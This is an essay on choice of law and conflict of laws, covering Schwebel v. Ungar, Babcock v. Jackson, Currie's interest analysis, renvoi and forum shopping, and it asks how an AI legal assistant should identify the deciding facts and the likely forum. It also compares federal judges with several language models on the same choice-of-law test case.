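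The Supreme Court of Canada's *Schwebel v. Ungar* (1964) shows how much can depend on classification. Hava Ungar married in Budapest in 1945. A few weeks later she and her husband left Hungary for good, intending to settle in Israel, and spent almost three years in camps for displaced persons in Germany and Italy. In October 1948, in a camp at Trani, Italy, they obtained a *get*, a Jewish religious divorce, before a rabbi. Israel recognised the divorce, but Italy and Hungary did not. They arrived in Israel a few weeks later.

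She lived in Israel with her parents for seven and a half years. While visiting relatives, she met Abram Schwebel, who lived in Ontario, and they married in Toronto in April 1957. They had a daughter. After the relationship broke down, he asked the Ontario courts to declare the marriage void because she had still been married to her first husband at the time of the wedding.

The main question was whether she had been free to marry in 1957. That depended on the law of Israel, where she was domiciled at the time, and under that law she was single. The incidental question was whether the divorce was valid. Ontario generally recognised a divorce only if the law of the husband's domicile recognised it when the couple obtained it. In October 1948 he was still domiciled in Hungary, so by that rule she had never been divorced.

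The trial judge declared the Toronto marriage void, but the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed his decision and the Supreme Court upheld the marriage. The Supreme Court held that, for the limited purpose of resolving the difficulty in this case, the relevant fact was her status under the law of her domicile when she remarried, not how she had acquired it. In effect, the court applied Israeli law to both questions. The ruling left open whether Ontario would have treated her as divorced for any other purpose, such as a claim to her first husband's estate.

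In a similar case, *Lawrence v Lawrence* (1985), the English Court of Appeal reached the same result through the opposite classification. A woman domiciled in Brazil had divorced in Nevada and remarried there immediately, although Brazil didn't recognise the divorce. Under Brazilian law she wasn't free to remarry, so the court treated the case as a question about recognising the divorce, not about her capacity to marry. Each court chose the classification that made the second marriage valid, and the judges probably had that result in mind when they chose.

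Canada has since changed the connecting factor for some weddings. A 2013 statute that Bornheim discusses upholds a marriage performed in Canada if it would be valid for a couple domiciled there, even if the law of the spouses' actual domicile would not let them marry. So a user planning a wedding in Toronto may need to tell an assistant less about their domicile than Hava Ungar had to tell the court. But if either partner has been married before, the assistant still needs to find out how and where that marriage ended.

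### Which fact to ask for

The table gives the usual deciding fact for seven kinds of question. The first three rows use two EU regulations, Rome I, a 2008 regulation on contracts, and Rome II, which covers accidents. The United Kingdom largely kept both when it left the Union. Courts elsewhere may use other connecting factors. The last column contains suggested wording that nobody has tested on users.

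| Kind of question | Deciding fact | Rule behind it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contract | The consumer's habitual residence, if the seller does business there or directs its business there | Rome I, Article 6, if the contract chooses no law | Where do you live, and does the shop sell to customers there? |
| Employment | The country in which or from which the employee habitually works | Rome I, Article 8, if the contract chooses no law | Where do you normally work? |
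| Road accident | The place of injury, or the country where both parties live if it is the same | Rome II, Article 4 | Where did it happen, and where do you and the other person live? |
| Ownership of land | The location of the land | A rule that nearly all legal systems share | Where is the land? |
| Inheritance | The last habitual residence of the person who died | EU Succession Regulation, Article 21; in England and most US states, land follows its location and other property follows the domicile of the person who died | Where were they living when they died, and what did they own? |
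| Income tax | The taxpayer's residence and the source of the income, plus citizenship for the United States | Each country's tax statutes, often with a treaty against double taxation | Where did you live that year, and where did you earn the money? |
| Criminal liability | The place of the act, and sometimes the nationality of the person who did it | The territorial principle: states punish offences committed on their own territory | Where did it happen? |

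The fact that determines the applicable law varies with the question. Suppose a woman lives in Lille, works in Ghent, owns a flat in Valencia and is on holiday in Porto. She asks an assistant about a refund from a French online shop, her unpaid overtime, a neighbour's claim to part of the flat's terrace, and whether she can drive after two glasses of wine. The refund depends on French law, the overtime on Belgian law, the terrace on Spanish law and the driving on Portuguese law. If the assistant asks where she is and relies on the reply, it will get only the driving question right. Knowing where she lives would help only with the refund.

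Many deciding facts are also tied to a particular time. Inheritance depends on where someone lived when they died, marital property depends on where a couple lived after their wedding, and Hava Ungar's freedom to marry depended on her domicile in April 1957.

The assistant also has to choose the right row. Someone who buys a kettle for their café rather than their kitchen isn't a consumer, so under Rome I the law of the seller's country would normally apply. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that an AI system has to identify whether a person is, say, a consumer or an employee before it can tell whether a special law applies. They also expect AI to struggle with connecting factors such as habitual residence, which judges interpret in context. They reason from the demands of the task and did not test any models, so their paper is better evidence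 of where to look for errors than of how often today's assistants make them.

A connecting factor can itself need interpretation, as it often does in employment cases. *EELC's review of the year 2017* (Even and Zwanenburg, 2018) discusses a Ryanair case in which the Court of Justice had to explain what "habitual place of work" means for cabin crew. The crew had Irish contracts and flew on Irish-registered aircraft, but started and ended their working days at Charleroi in Belgium. The court told national judges to look at all the circumstances and give significant weight to the crew's home base, and it refused to equate the place of work with the nationality of the aircraft. The case was about which court had jurisdiction, but Rome I uses much the same test to find the applicable law. A flight attendant asked "Where do you normally work?" might not name a country, so an assistant would do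 better to ask where the working day starts and ends.

### Splitting a user's message

Suppose a user writes, "My mother died in Málaga in March. She was German but had lived there for twelve years, and she left no will. I'm her only child and I live in Cologne. How much of her Spanish flat do I inherit, and will I owe German tax on it?"

The message raises two legal issues, and the user has already given the main fact for each. The share of the flat is an inheritance issue, so under the Succession Regulation it is governed by the law of the mother's last habitual residence, which is Spanish law. Her nationality would matter only if she had chosen German law, a choice normally made in a will.

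The Succession Regulation excludes tax, so tax is a separate issue. Under the German inheritance tax statute, as quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), Germany taxes the entire transfer if either the deceased or the person inheriting is resident in Germany. The user lives in Cologne, so German tax law applies to the flat. Allowances may reduce the bill to nothing, and Spain may tax the flat too. If the user lived in Vienna instead, the mother's twelve years abroad would matter, because the statute treats German citizens as residents for up to five years after they leave. If she had moved only four years before her death, Germany could still have taxed the whole inheritance.

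An assistant that relied on the same city for both issues would get the inheritance wrong if it chose Cologne and the tax wrong if it chose Málaga. Linna and Linna consider a system in which separate AI agents find the competent court and the applicable law, and another agent reviews the result. A similar division could work here, with one agent for each issue, but each agent would still have to pick the right fact from the message.

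The assistant doesn't know whether the mother was married when she died. If she was, her husband may have rights in the flat, and the assistant would have to work out what belonged to him before calculating the user's share. That could depend on where the couple first lived together after their wedding. The assistant could therefore explain the inheritance under Spanish law and the tax under German law, with a scope statement for each, and ask whether the mother left a husband.

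## Fixed rules, flexible standards and compared policies

An assistant can rely on a list of deciding facts, like the one in the previous section, only where the law specifies one fact in advance. In accident cases, many American courts instead weigh several facts together or consider why each state passed its law and whether that reason applies to the people in the case.

The best-known case on the subject began on 16 September 1960, when Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, for a weekend in Canada with her friends Mr and Mrs Jackson, who also lived in Rochester. In Ontario, Mr Jackson lost control of the car and hit a stone wall, seriously injuring Babcock. She sued him in New York. Ontario then had a "guest statute", which barred passengers from claiming against a driver unless the driver was in the business of carrying passengers for payment. New York had no such law, so her claim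 could succeed only if Ontario law didn't apply.

### Fixed rules

New York courts had long applied the law of the place of the wrong, which for a car crash is the place where it happened. Two lower courts followed that rule and rejected Babcock's claim. The rule rested on the theory that a right to damages arises under the law of the place of injury, and so extends only as far as that law allows. The rule is also practical, because anyone who knows where the accident happened knows which law applies, and every court that uses the rule will choose the same law.

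But the place of an accident can be a matter of chance. In *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961), a New York passenger had died in a plane crash in Massachusetts, where the law limited damages for a death. New York's highest court refused to apply the limit, pointing out that bad weather can take a plane over a state the passenger never intended to visit.

The EU's Rome II regulation also starts from the place of injury, with the exception already described for parties who live in the same country. Article 4 adds an escape clause, under which the court applies another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country. Suppose a Munich firm sends a Lyon-based freelance photographer to Lisbon under a contract governed by German law, and the firm's driver injures her there. The court would start from Portuguese law, but the contract is a reason to consider German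 law. The word "manifestly" is meant to stop judges from abandoning the main rule whenever another country seems slightly closer.

Under Rome II, New York law would govern Babcock's claim because she and Jackson both lived there. The regulation treats New York and Ontario as separate countries for this purpose, since each has its own accident law.

### The most significant relationship

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which set out the principles of American case law for courts to adopt if they wish. Its first Restatement of Conflict of Laws applied the law of the place of the wrong. Under the Restatement (Second), completed in 1969, courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the parties. They consider where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened,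 where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centred. They also weigh broader matters, such as the policies of the states involved and the need for predictable results.

In Babcock's case, two of the four contacts (the injury and the driving) were in Ontario, and the other two (the parties' homes and their friendship) were in New York. Counting contacts therefore doesn't settle the case, and the court has to decide which ones matter more for the issue in dispute. According to a comment in the Restatement, if the parties live in the same state, and particularly if their relationship is centred there, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship on the issue of damages. This favours New York, though "likely" leaves a judge some room to decide otherwise.

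In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), the New York Court of Appeals quoted an early draft of this standard and allowed the claim by five votes to two. The trip had begun in New York and was due to end there, and Jackson kept and licensed his car in the state. The majority treated his driving and the passenger's right to sue as separate issues. If the parties had disagreed about whether he drove carelessly, the court would have looked to Ontario's rules of the road. But the majority reasoned that whether a passenger can sue her host at all shouldn't change each time the car crosses a border.

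Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting, called phrases like "significant contacts" catchwords that can't define a principle of law. He also asked what would happen if one car carried passengers from several states with different rules. Under the majority's approach, people hurt in the same crash could have different rights against the same driver.

### Comparing policies

Four years before the *Babcock* decision, Currie (1959) argued in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* that courts would be better off without choice-of-law rules. In his view, judges can work out whom a law is meant to benefit by ordinary interpretation, much as they decide whether a statute covers a marginal domestic case. A state has an interest in a case if applying its law would serve that law's purpose. The court should apply its own law unless the foreign state has an interest and the forum has none.

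Currie's main example was *Milliken v. Pratt* (1878), a judgment by Chief Justice Gray of Massachusetts. Sarah Pratt, who lived in Massachusetts, signed a guarantee for goods her husband was buying on credit from merchants in Portland, Maine, and he posted it to them. Maine allowed a married woman to make any contract, but Massachusetts didn't then allow her to guarantee her husband's debts. When the merchants sued her in Massachusetts, the court held that the contract was made in Maine, where they had received the guarantee and acted on it, and that Maine law made it binding.

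Gray defended the fixed rule on commercial grounds. People often traded across state lines by post or through agents, and a merchant couldn't be expected to find out where each customer lived and what the law was there. Massachusetts had also changed its own law in 1874, before the merchants sued, so enforcing the guarantee no longer conflicted with any state policy.

In a 1958 article, Currie varied the facts of this case to see when the two states' policies would actually conflict. The table simplifies his analysis. It uses the laws in force when Pratt signed, and assumes that Massachusetts wanted to protect wives who lived there, while Maine wanted merchants who traded there to collect what they were owed.

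| Wife lives in | Merchant is in | State with an interest | Kind of case | Law Currie would apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | True conflict | Forum law |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | False conflict | Massachusetts |
| Maine | Maine | Maine | False conflict | Maine |
| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | No state interested | Forum law |

In the second row, a fixed rule can do harm without any benefit. If a Massachusetts wife gives a guarantee to a Massachusetts merchant while both are visiting Portland, the place-of-contracting rule selects Maine law. She loses the protection Massachusetts intended for her, and no Maine merchant benefits.

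The first row is the real case, leaving aside the change in Massachusetts law. Under Currie's method, Pratt would win in Massachusetts and lose in Maine. Currie accepted this because he thought a legislature should decide which state's policy gives way. He argued that courts lack both the information and the democratic authority to rank two states' policies.

In 1963 William Baxter, another American law professor, proposed a different solution for true conflicts, called comparative impairment. The court applies the law of the state whose policy would suffer more from being disregarded. The Supreme Court of California used this test in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976). A Nevada casino had kept serving a Californian couple who were already drunk, and on the way home the wife drove into a motorcyclist in California. California held businesses that served drunk customers liable for such accidents,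 but Nevada did not. The court applied Californian law. It reasoned that California could hardly protect people on its roads if it exempted casinos that advertised to its residents, whereas Nevada would lose little because it already made serving obviously drunk people a crime. Under Baxter's test, judges don't have to decide which policy is wiser, but they still have to estimate how much each state would lose.

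Interest analysis resolves Babcock easily if the New York judges were right about the two laws. They thought Ontario's statute was meant to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to defraud insurers, and that Ontario had no reason to protect a New York driver's insurer. New York's policy was to make careless drivers compensate their passengers. On that reading, only New York had a policy at stake, so this was a false conflict and there was no need to compare impairments.

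### Why New York returned to rules

The judges may have been wrong about the purpose of Ontario's statute. In *Neumeier v. Kuehner*, Chief Judge Fuld (1972), who had also written the *Babcock* opinion, conceded that later research suggested the statute may have been meant, perhaps solely, to protect drivers from ungrateful guests. If it was meant to protect every driver on Ontario's roads, *Babcock* was a true conflict. Under Currie's method, a New York court would still have applied New York law, but an Ontario court would have dismissed Babcock's claim. Legislatures often leave no clear record of why they passed a law, so a judge who has to infer the purpose can easily choose one that supports a particular result.

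Results also became hard to predict. In *Dym v. Gordon* (1965), two New Yorkers attending a summer session at the University of Colorado were in a crash there. The New York Court of Appeals explained that in *Babcock* it had identified the policies behind the laws and then each place's interest in applying them. This time it applied Colorado's guest statute. Four years later, in *Tooker v. Lopez*, New Yorkers at college in Michigan were in a crash there, and the court applied New York law. Fuld admitted that the decisions since *Babcock* had been inconsistent.

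Another objection is that the method favours the forum's law and its residents. Forum law applies in two of the four rows of the table, and a claimant who can choose between courts may be able to choose the result. Currie replied that the US Constitution limits how far a state can discriminate against outsiders, and that a state can take a restrained view of its own policy. Nebraska, for example, first refused to enforce loans from other states at interest rates above its own limit. It later accepted them if the other state's law rested on a similar principle, because a slightly different ceiling still served Nebraska's aim of protecting borrowers from unreasonable rates.

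He also doubted that fixed rules were as predictable as their defenders claimed. A judge who disliked the result could reclassify the question, reinterpret the connecting factor or invoke public policy. Two cases lend him some support. A Canadian court in 1964 and an English court in 1985 chose opposite classifications, and each choice allowed the court to uphold a second marriage.

Klerman's *Bias in Choice of Law* (2023), which used a database of vehicle accident cases and an experiment, supports the objection only in part. It found some evidence that state courts favour their own residents and that both state and federal courts favour plaintiffs, but no evidence that either favours forum law as such.

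*Neumeier* is the case Currie's method handles worst. In May 1969 Arthur Kuehner drove from Buffalo, New York, to Fort Erie, Ontario, to pick up Amie Neumeier, who lived there. A train hit the car at an Ontario level crossing and killed both men. Neumeier's widow sued Kuehner's estate in New York. By then Ontario had amended its statute to let a passenger recover for gross negligence, but not for ordinary carelessness.

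If Ontario's law protects Ontario drivers and New York's law compensates New York passengers, neither state has an interest in a claim by an Ontario passenger against a New York driver. The case belongs in the fourth row of the table, so Currie would apply forum law and let the widow recover for ordinary carelessness. Fuld applied Ontario law instead, on the ground that New York had no good reason to give an Ontario passenger, injured in Ontario, more than Ontario did. He set out three rules for future claims by passengers:

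1. If the passenger and driver live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law applies.
2. If they live in different states and the accident happens in the home state of one of them, that person can generally rely on home law where it is favourable. A driver at home who isn't liable under local law doesn't become liable under the passenger's law, and a passenger injured at home can recover under local law even if the visiting driver's state would bar the claim.
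3. In other cases the law of the place of the accident normally applies, unless another law would better serve the purposes of the laws involved without disrupting relations between states or creating great uncertainty for litigants.

The next table compares the approaches. The entries for the Restatement (Second) are only the likelier results.

| Approach | *Babcock* | *Neumeier* |
|---|---|---|
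| Place of the wrong | Ontario | Ontario |
| Rome II, Article 4 | New York, where both lived | Ontario |
| Restatement (Second) | Probably New York | Probably Ontario |
| Currie's interest analysis in a New York court | New York, the only state with an interest | New York, as forum law |
| The *Neumeier* rules | New York, under the first rule | Ontario, under the third |

Two legal systems with different histories had thus adopted much the same rule. Courts apply the law of the place of the accident, with an exception for people whose home is in the same state or country and a limited way out for unusual cases. Judge Bergan, dissenting in *Neumeier*, thought the exception was unjust because New York would now let a New York passenger sue a New York driver over an accident in Ontario, but would hold an Ontario passenger in the same car to Ontario's stricter test. Fuld answered that the difference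 arose because the two places had different laws, and was not a penalty for being an outsider.

The American Law Institute is also moving towards narrower rules. It began work on a Restatement (Third) in 2014 and has been approving it in parts. The drafts divide choice of law into two questions, first which states' laws extend to the case and then which law has priority. They also turn the patterns in past decisions into rules for particular issues. Many state courts still follow the Restatement (Second).

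### Testing judges and models on the same case

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether judges follow a fixed rule more closely than a standard. They gave 61 US federal judges an imaginary case in which a woman was badly injured in a car driven by her friend. Her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life were worth $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the whole sum, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes and a file containing findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the authorities cited.

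Klerman and Spamann varied three things. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, and others in South Dakota, which follows the Restatement (Second). The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the two friends always lived in the other state. The file also made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, for instance by describing one as a paramedic and the other as a drug dealer.

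Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same file to OpenAI's GPT-5, running each of the file's eight versions 25 times, for 200 runs in all. Their paper also breaks down the judges' decisions. In the table, the "designated" law is the one that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. Klerman and Spamann took South Dakota's standard to require the law of the state where both friends lived.

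| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Designated law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges chose the designated law in 32 of 61 cases (52%), while GPT-5 chose it every time. Sympathy for one party had no detectable effect on the judges' choices or GPT-5's.

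The judges did better with the rule (10 of 13) than with the standard (22 of 48), but the comparison is shaky because so few had the rule. The gap is statistically significant on some tests but not on others. An earlier version of the paper by Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards", while the published abstract reports weak evidence at best. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted under the paper's title, Klerman and Spamann add that judges with the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. The table shows that 26 of 48 did, barely more than half.

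Damages may explain the pattern better. The designated law capped damages for 28 of the 61 judges, but only 19 judges applied the cap. In South Dakota, 16 of 25 judges followed the designated law when it gave Parker full compensation, but only 6 of 23 did when it limited her to a third. Posner and Saran suggest that judges saw the cap as unjust to a badly injured person and that the standard allowed them to avoid it. The two judges who refused to apply Kansas law in Wyoming both invoked a public policy exception, one of the escape devices Currie had described.

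The judges may also have made a mistake about timing. Rodgers moved to the forum state after the accident, but the relevant question is where the two friends lived when it happened. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the designated law, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. None of the 17 who chose Nebraska against the designated law mentioned the cap. They may not have stated their real reason, but the opinions are at least as consistent with a mistake about timing. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

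GPT-5's perfect score also needs qualifying, because Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The authorities in the file let a court depart from the law of the parties' home state for various reasons. One judge who chose Kansas listed quite a few, including that Parker was treated there and that the rental car and its insurance were connected with the state. If that was a permissible judgment, only the Wyoming cases have a clear right answer. In those cases, 10 of 13 judges and all 100 GPT-5 runs were right. GPT-5's 100 identical choices in the South Dakota cases show consistency, but not necessarily accuracy.

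Running one model repeatedly is also like asking one judge the same question many times, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, so they tested other models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and the older GPT-4o 90%, while o4-mini scored 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the fixed rule. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of what the court's own doctrine required.

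GPT-4o's mistakes looked much like the judges'. All 21 came in South Dakota cases where it chose Nebraska, and in 12 of them it relied on where the parties lived after the accident. Unlike the judges, it mentioned the cap as a reason in seven of the 21.

None of this tests whether a model can find the right law for an ordinary user. GPT-5 had a file that identified which state's court it was sitting in and included the choice-of-law authorities, and it had to pick between two named states. Wang and Suresh point out that most studies of legal reasoning start from a known setting like this, whereas an assistant first has to infer the jurisdiction.

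The file was also out of date. The Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the damages cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment but before GPT-5 did. When Posner and Saran gave the model the file and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes each time. That was correct for the experiment but would be wrong for someone injured in Kansas today.

### Comparing results before choosing a law

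As with a question that names no location, an assistant should first check whether the candidate laws would give different answers. This is an inference from the legal technique, since none of these studies tested it. If Parker's pain and suffering had been worth $200,000, she would have received the same sum under Nebraska law as under Kansas law, despite the Kansas cap. An assistant could have told her so without asking where the accident happened or where anyone lived. At $750,000, the two laws differ by half a million dollars, so the assistant needs those facts.

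A false conflict can also mean that the laws differ but only one state has a policy at stake. An assistant should be much more hesitant to rely on this kind, because it requires guessing at the laws' purposes, while comparing what they would give the user requires only their content. Language models can readily produce a plausible purpose for any statute, and New York's highest court was probably wrong about the purpose of Ontario's even after hearing full argument. The guess also helps only if the court that hears the case uses interest analysis.

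Where a choice is unavoidable, a stated rule is usually more useful to people who have to plan. A driver deciding before a trip how much insurance to carry can act on "the law of the place of the accident applies, unless you and your passenger live in the same state", but can do little with a list of contacts to weigh. A stated rule also makes errors easier to catch. If GPT-4.1 told a user that it was applying the law of the friends' home state, a Wyoming lawyer would see the mistake at once.

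Rome II suggests a workable pattern for an assistant's instructions. They would name one main fact that determines which jurisdiction's law applies to each kind of question, list a few exceptions, and let the assistant depart from these rules only if it gives the reason in its answer.

But an assistant shouldn't make a court's approach sound more definite than it is. Suppose Parker asks which law a South Dakota judge will apply after an accident in Kansas. GPT-5 answered "Nebraska" every time, but 9 of the 25 judges with those facts chose Kansas, and two judges picked at random from that group would agree only 52% of the time. The assistant should tell her that the argument for Nebraska law is stronger but could still lose, especially if she is deciding whether to accept a settlement.

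The answer also depends on where Rodgers moves after the crash. If he moves to South Dakota, Parker has a good claim to $750,000, but if he moves to Wyoming, the fixed rule limits her to $250,000. So an assistant can't tell her what to expect until it knows which court will hear the case, even if it knows where the accident happened and where both friends lived.

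## Which authority will decide, and by whose rules

Legal systems mostly have their own choice-of-law rules, so two courts can apply different laws to the same facts and both be right under their own rules. This is why Parker's prospects depended on whether the driver had moved to Wyoming or South Dakota.

An AI assistant is not a court in any jurisdiction, so it has no choice-of-law rules of its own. A developer could write some, for instance that the law of the user's home always applies, but no court would follow them, and a user who relied on such a rule would get the right answer only when the court's own rules led to the same law. Any choice-of-law rules in an assistant's instructions, including ones modelled on Rome II, are better understood as shortcuts for predicting what a real authority will do.

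### A flat in Nice

A court's choice-of-law rule may select a foreign country's law in a case where that country's own courts would apply a different law. Courts therefore sometimes have to take the foreign country's choice-of-law rules into account too, which is called renvoi, French for "sending back".

Suppose a British widow dies in Bristol, where she had always lived. Her will leaves everything to a friend, including a flat in Nice worth €300,000, and her only child, a daughter, objects. English law largely lets people leave their property to anyone they like, although a court can award something to close relatives and dependants. French law reserves half of the estate for an only child. If French law governs the flat, the daughter has a claim worth €150,000, leaving aside debts and earlier gifts.

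Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the Succession Regulation of the earlier examples, a French court would reason as follows:

1. The court checks whether it is competent. Article 4 gives general competence to the courts of the EU country where the deceased last lived, which doesn't help because she lived in England. But Article 10 lets French courts rule on her assets in France. If she had been a French citizen, they could have ruled on her whole estate.
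2. Article 21 selects the law of her last habitual residence. The United Kingdom has several legal systems, and Article 36 narrows the choice to the law of England and Wales.
3. Under Article 34, the court must include English choice-of-law rules if they refer to the law of an EU country, or to the law of another non-EU country that would apply its own law.
4. The English choice-of-law rule for inheriting land refers to the law of the place where the land lies, which is France.
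5. The court accepts that reference and applies French inheritance law, so the daughter can claim half the value of the flat.

An assistant that stopped at Article 21 would describe English law, and the daughter might give up a good claim.

The European Union accepts renvoi in such cases for the sake of international consistency, according to the regulation's introductory recitals. The regulation generally aims for a single law to govern everything a person leaves, but renvoi divides the widow's estate. Her savings in a Bristol bank stay under English law because the English rule for movable property applies the law of her domicile, which was also England.

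### When two systems defer to each other

An English court dealing with the flat would start from its own rule for land, which selects French law. English courts have traditionally tried to decide such cases as the foreign court would. A French court would end up applying French inheritance law, so an English court should too, and the daughter would get the same answer in both countries.

That agreement depends on the two courts treating renvoi differently. In the table, the choice-of-law rules for the flat stay the same, and only how each court treats the other country's rules changes.

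| French court | English court | Law applied in France | Law applied in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores English choice-of-law rules | Ignores French choice-of-law rules | English | French |
| Accepts the reference back | Ignores French choice-of-law rules | French | French |
| Accepts the reference back | Accepts the reference back | French | English |
| Accepts the reference back | Decides as a French court would | French | French |
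| Decides as an English court would | Decides as a French court would | No answer | No answer |

If both courts ignore renvoi, each applies the other's law, and the daughter wins only in England. If both accept the reference back, each applies its own law, and she wins only in France. If each tries to decide as the other would, neither can settle on a law to apply. Deferring to another system produces agreement only when that system doesn't defer in the same way.

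Rome I and Rome II avoid the problem by excluding renvoi for contracts and accidents. The usual explanation for contracts is that two firms that agree on Swiss law mean Swiss contract law, not the Swiss rules for selecting another country's law. For accidents, Rome II's own rules are meant to select the most closely connected country, and consulting that country's choice-of-law rules would reopen the question. The Succession Regulation excludes renvoi for similar reasons if the deceased chose a law, or if the court has departed from the law of the last residence because the deceased was manifestly more closely connected to another country.

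Renvoi also requires a court to find out how foreign judges apply their own choice-of-law rules, which can be hard. In *Neilson v Overseas Projects Corporation* (2005), an Australian woman fell down the stairs of a flat in Wuhan provided by her husband's employer, and sued the employer in Western Australia six years later. The Australian rule selected Chinese law, under which she was too late. But a Chinese statute said that courts "may" apply the law of the parties' shared nationality or domicile. A majority of the High Court of Australia took this as a reference back to Australian law, and her claim survived. To reach that result, the judges had to decide how a Chinese court would have used its discretion.

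An assistant can therefore skip renvoi for contracts and accidents that will come before an EU court, but not for an inheritance that involves a country outside the EU.

### Shopping for a court

If the court affects the result, people will try to choose the court, a practice called forum shopping. In the United States, federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, and by the early twentieth century they often decided these disputes under their own judge-made law. According to the Federal Judicial Center, that law was generally more favorable to corporate defendants than state law, which gave companies a strong incentive to move cases from state to federal court.

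The Supreme Court ended this in 1938 by requiring federal courts to follow state law in such disputes. *Klaxon Co. v. Stentor Elec. Mfg. Co.* (1941) extended the requirement to choice-of-law rules. A New York company had sued a Delaware company over a contract in the federal court in Delaware and won $100,000 from a jury. A New York statute added interest to such awards, and at 6% a year over the ten years since the case began, the interest came to roughly $60,000. The appeal court cited no Delaware authority and allowed the interest because it thought the "better view" was that New York law governed it.

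The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a federal court in Delaware has to use the choice-of-law rules of Delaware's state courts, because otherwise the result would depend on whether a state or federal court heard the case. The justices accepted that federal courts in different states would then reach different results. They didn't decide whether Delaware's courts would allow the interest, and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide that question.

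The differences that remain between states' laws can decide whether a claim survives, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ferens v. John Deere Co.* (1990). Albert Ferens lost his right hand in a combine harvester on his Pennsylvania farm and missed that state's two-year deadline for injury claims. In the third year, he and his wife sued the manufacturer in a federal court in Mississippi, where the company did business. Under the *Klaxon* rule, that court had to apply the same law as Mississippi's own courts, which would use Pennsylvania law for the injury but Mississippi's six-year deadline for filing.

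The couple then asked the Mississippi court to transfer the case to Pennsylvania, because the claim had no connection with Mississippi and none of the witnesses lived there. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the six-year limit still applied after the transfer. The federal court in Pennsylvania therefore had to hear a claim that it would have dismissed if the couple had originally filed it there.

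If Ferens had asked an assistant in that third year whether he was too late to sue, "yes" would have been correct for a Pennsylvania court but could have led him to give up the claim.

### Answering for the authority that will decide

These cases suggest that an assistant should base its answer on what the authority likely to decide the matter would conclude, and name any other forum that could plausibly reach a different result. The authority may be a court, a tax office or a registry. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly described law, from a client's point of view, as a prediction of what courts will do. Applying his view to assistants is an inference. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* addresses a different question, namely which country's law governs liability claims about AI systems.

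The assistant would first work out what the user wants to obtain or avoid, such as money, an entry in a register or a fine. It would then identify who can grant or impose it and which rules that authority uses. The assistant has to report those rules even if others seem fairer, just as a federal court under *Klaxon* has to establish "what the state law is, not what it ought to be".

One piece of property can involve several authorities. A French notary will normally handle the transfer of the flat in Nice. The land register follows French rules on documents and may require proof that the heirs have paid any tax due. The French tax office applies French tax law whichever country's law governs the inheritance. The assistant could tell the daughter, "French courts would apply French inheritance law to the flat, and that law reserves half for an only child. An English court should reach the same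 result. Inheritance tax is a separate question for the French tax office."

The proposal is harder to apply when several courts could hear the case, but the choice of court doesn't always change which law applies. The woman from Lyon in the earlier example could sue the driver in Munich, where he lives, or in Lisbon, where he hit her. Both courts would apply Portuguese law under Rome II, so the assistant can tell her what that law provides without predicting where she'll sue.

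The widow might instead have spent most of each year in Nice while always meaning to return to Bristol, where she kept €200,000 in a bank. A French court might well find that she was habitually resident in France. It would then have jurisdiction over her whole estate and apply French law to all of it, entitling the daughter to €100,000 of the savings as well as half the value of the flat. An English court would probably consider the widow still domiciled in England and apply English law to the savings.

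The United Kingdom isn't bound by the Succession Regulation, and the money is in Bristol. Under Article 12, a French court can exclude assets outside the EU from its ruling if the country where they are is unlikely to recognise it. The assistant should therefore tell the daughter about the French result but warn her that an English court may make the final decision on the savings.

The person who sues usually chooses the forum, so an assistant advising Ferens should have mentioned that other states had longer time limits, and one advising the manufacturer should have warned it not to assume the claim had expired after two years. If courts in two EU countries receive the same inheritance case, the second must wait until the first has decided whether it has jurisdiction. So whether anyone has already started proceedings is one of the most useful questions an assistant can ask.

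Most legal questions never reach an authority. The tenant in Brooklyn will probably settle the deposit with the landlord by email. The likely authority still matters, because both of them will bargain based on what they think a New York court would do. It also matters to someone writing a will or buying insurance, but there the dispute is further off and the likely forum may change when people move.

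Predicting what an authority will do doesn't always tell users how to obey the law. If a city requires a permit for a street stall but never checks, the authority will do nothing, but the user still needs a permit. The assistant should report the rule the authority would apply if it did decide, and keep the likelihood of enforcement separate. If a student asks how French and English inheritance law differ, no authority is involved, and the student has already specified which laws to compare.

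### Can a model find the competent court?

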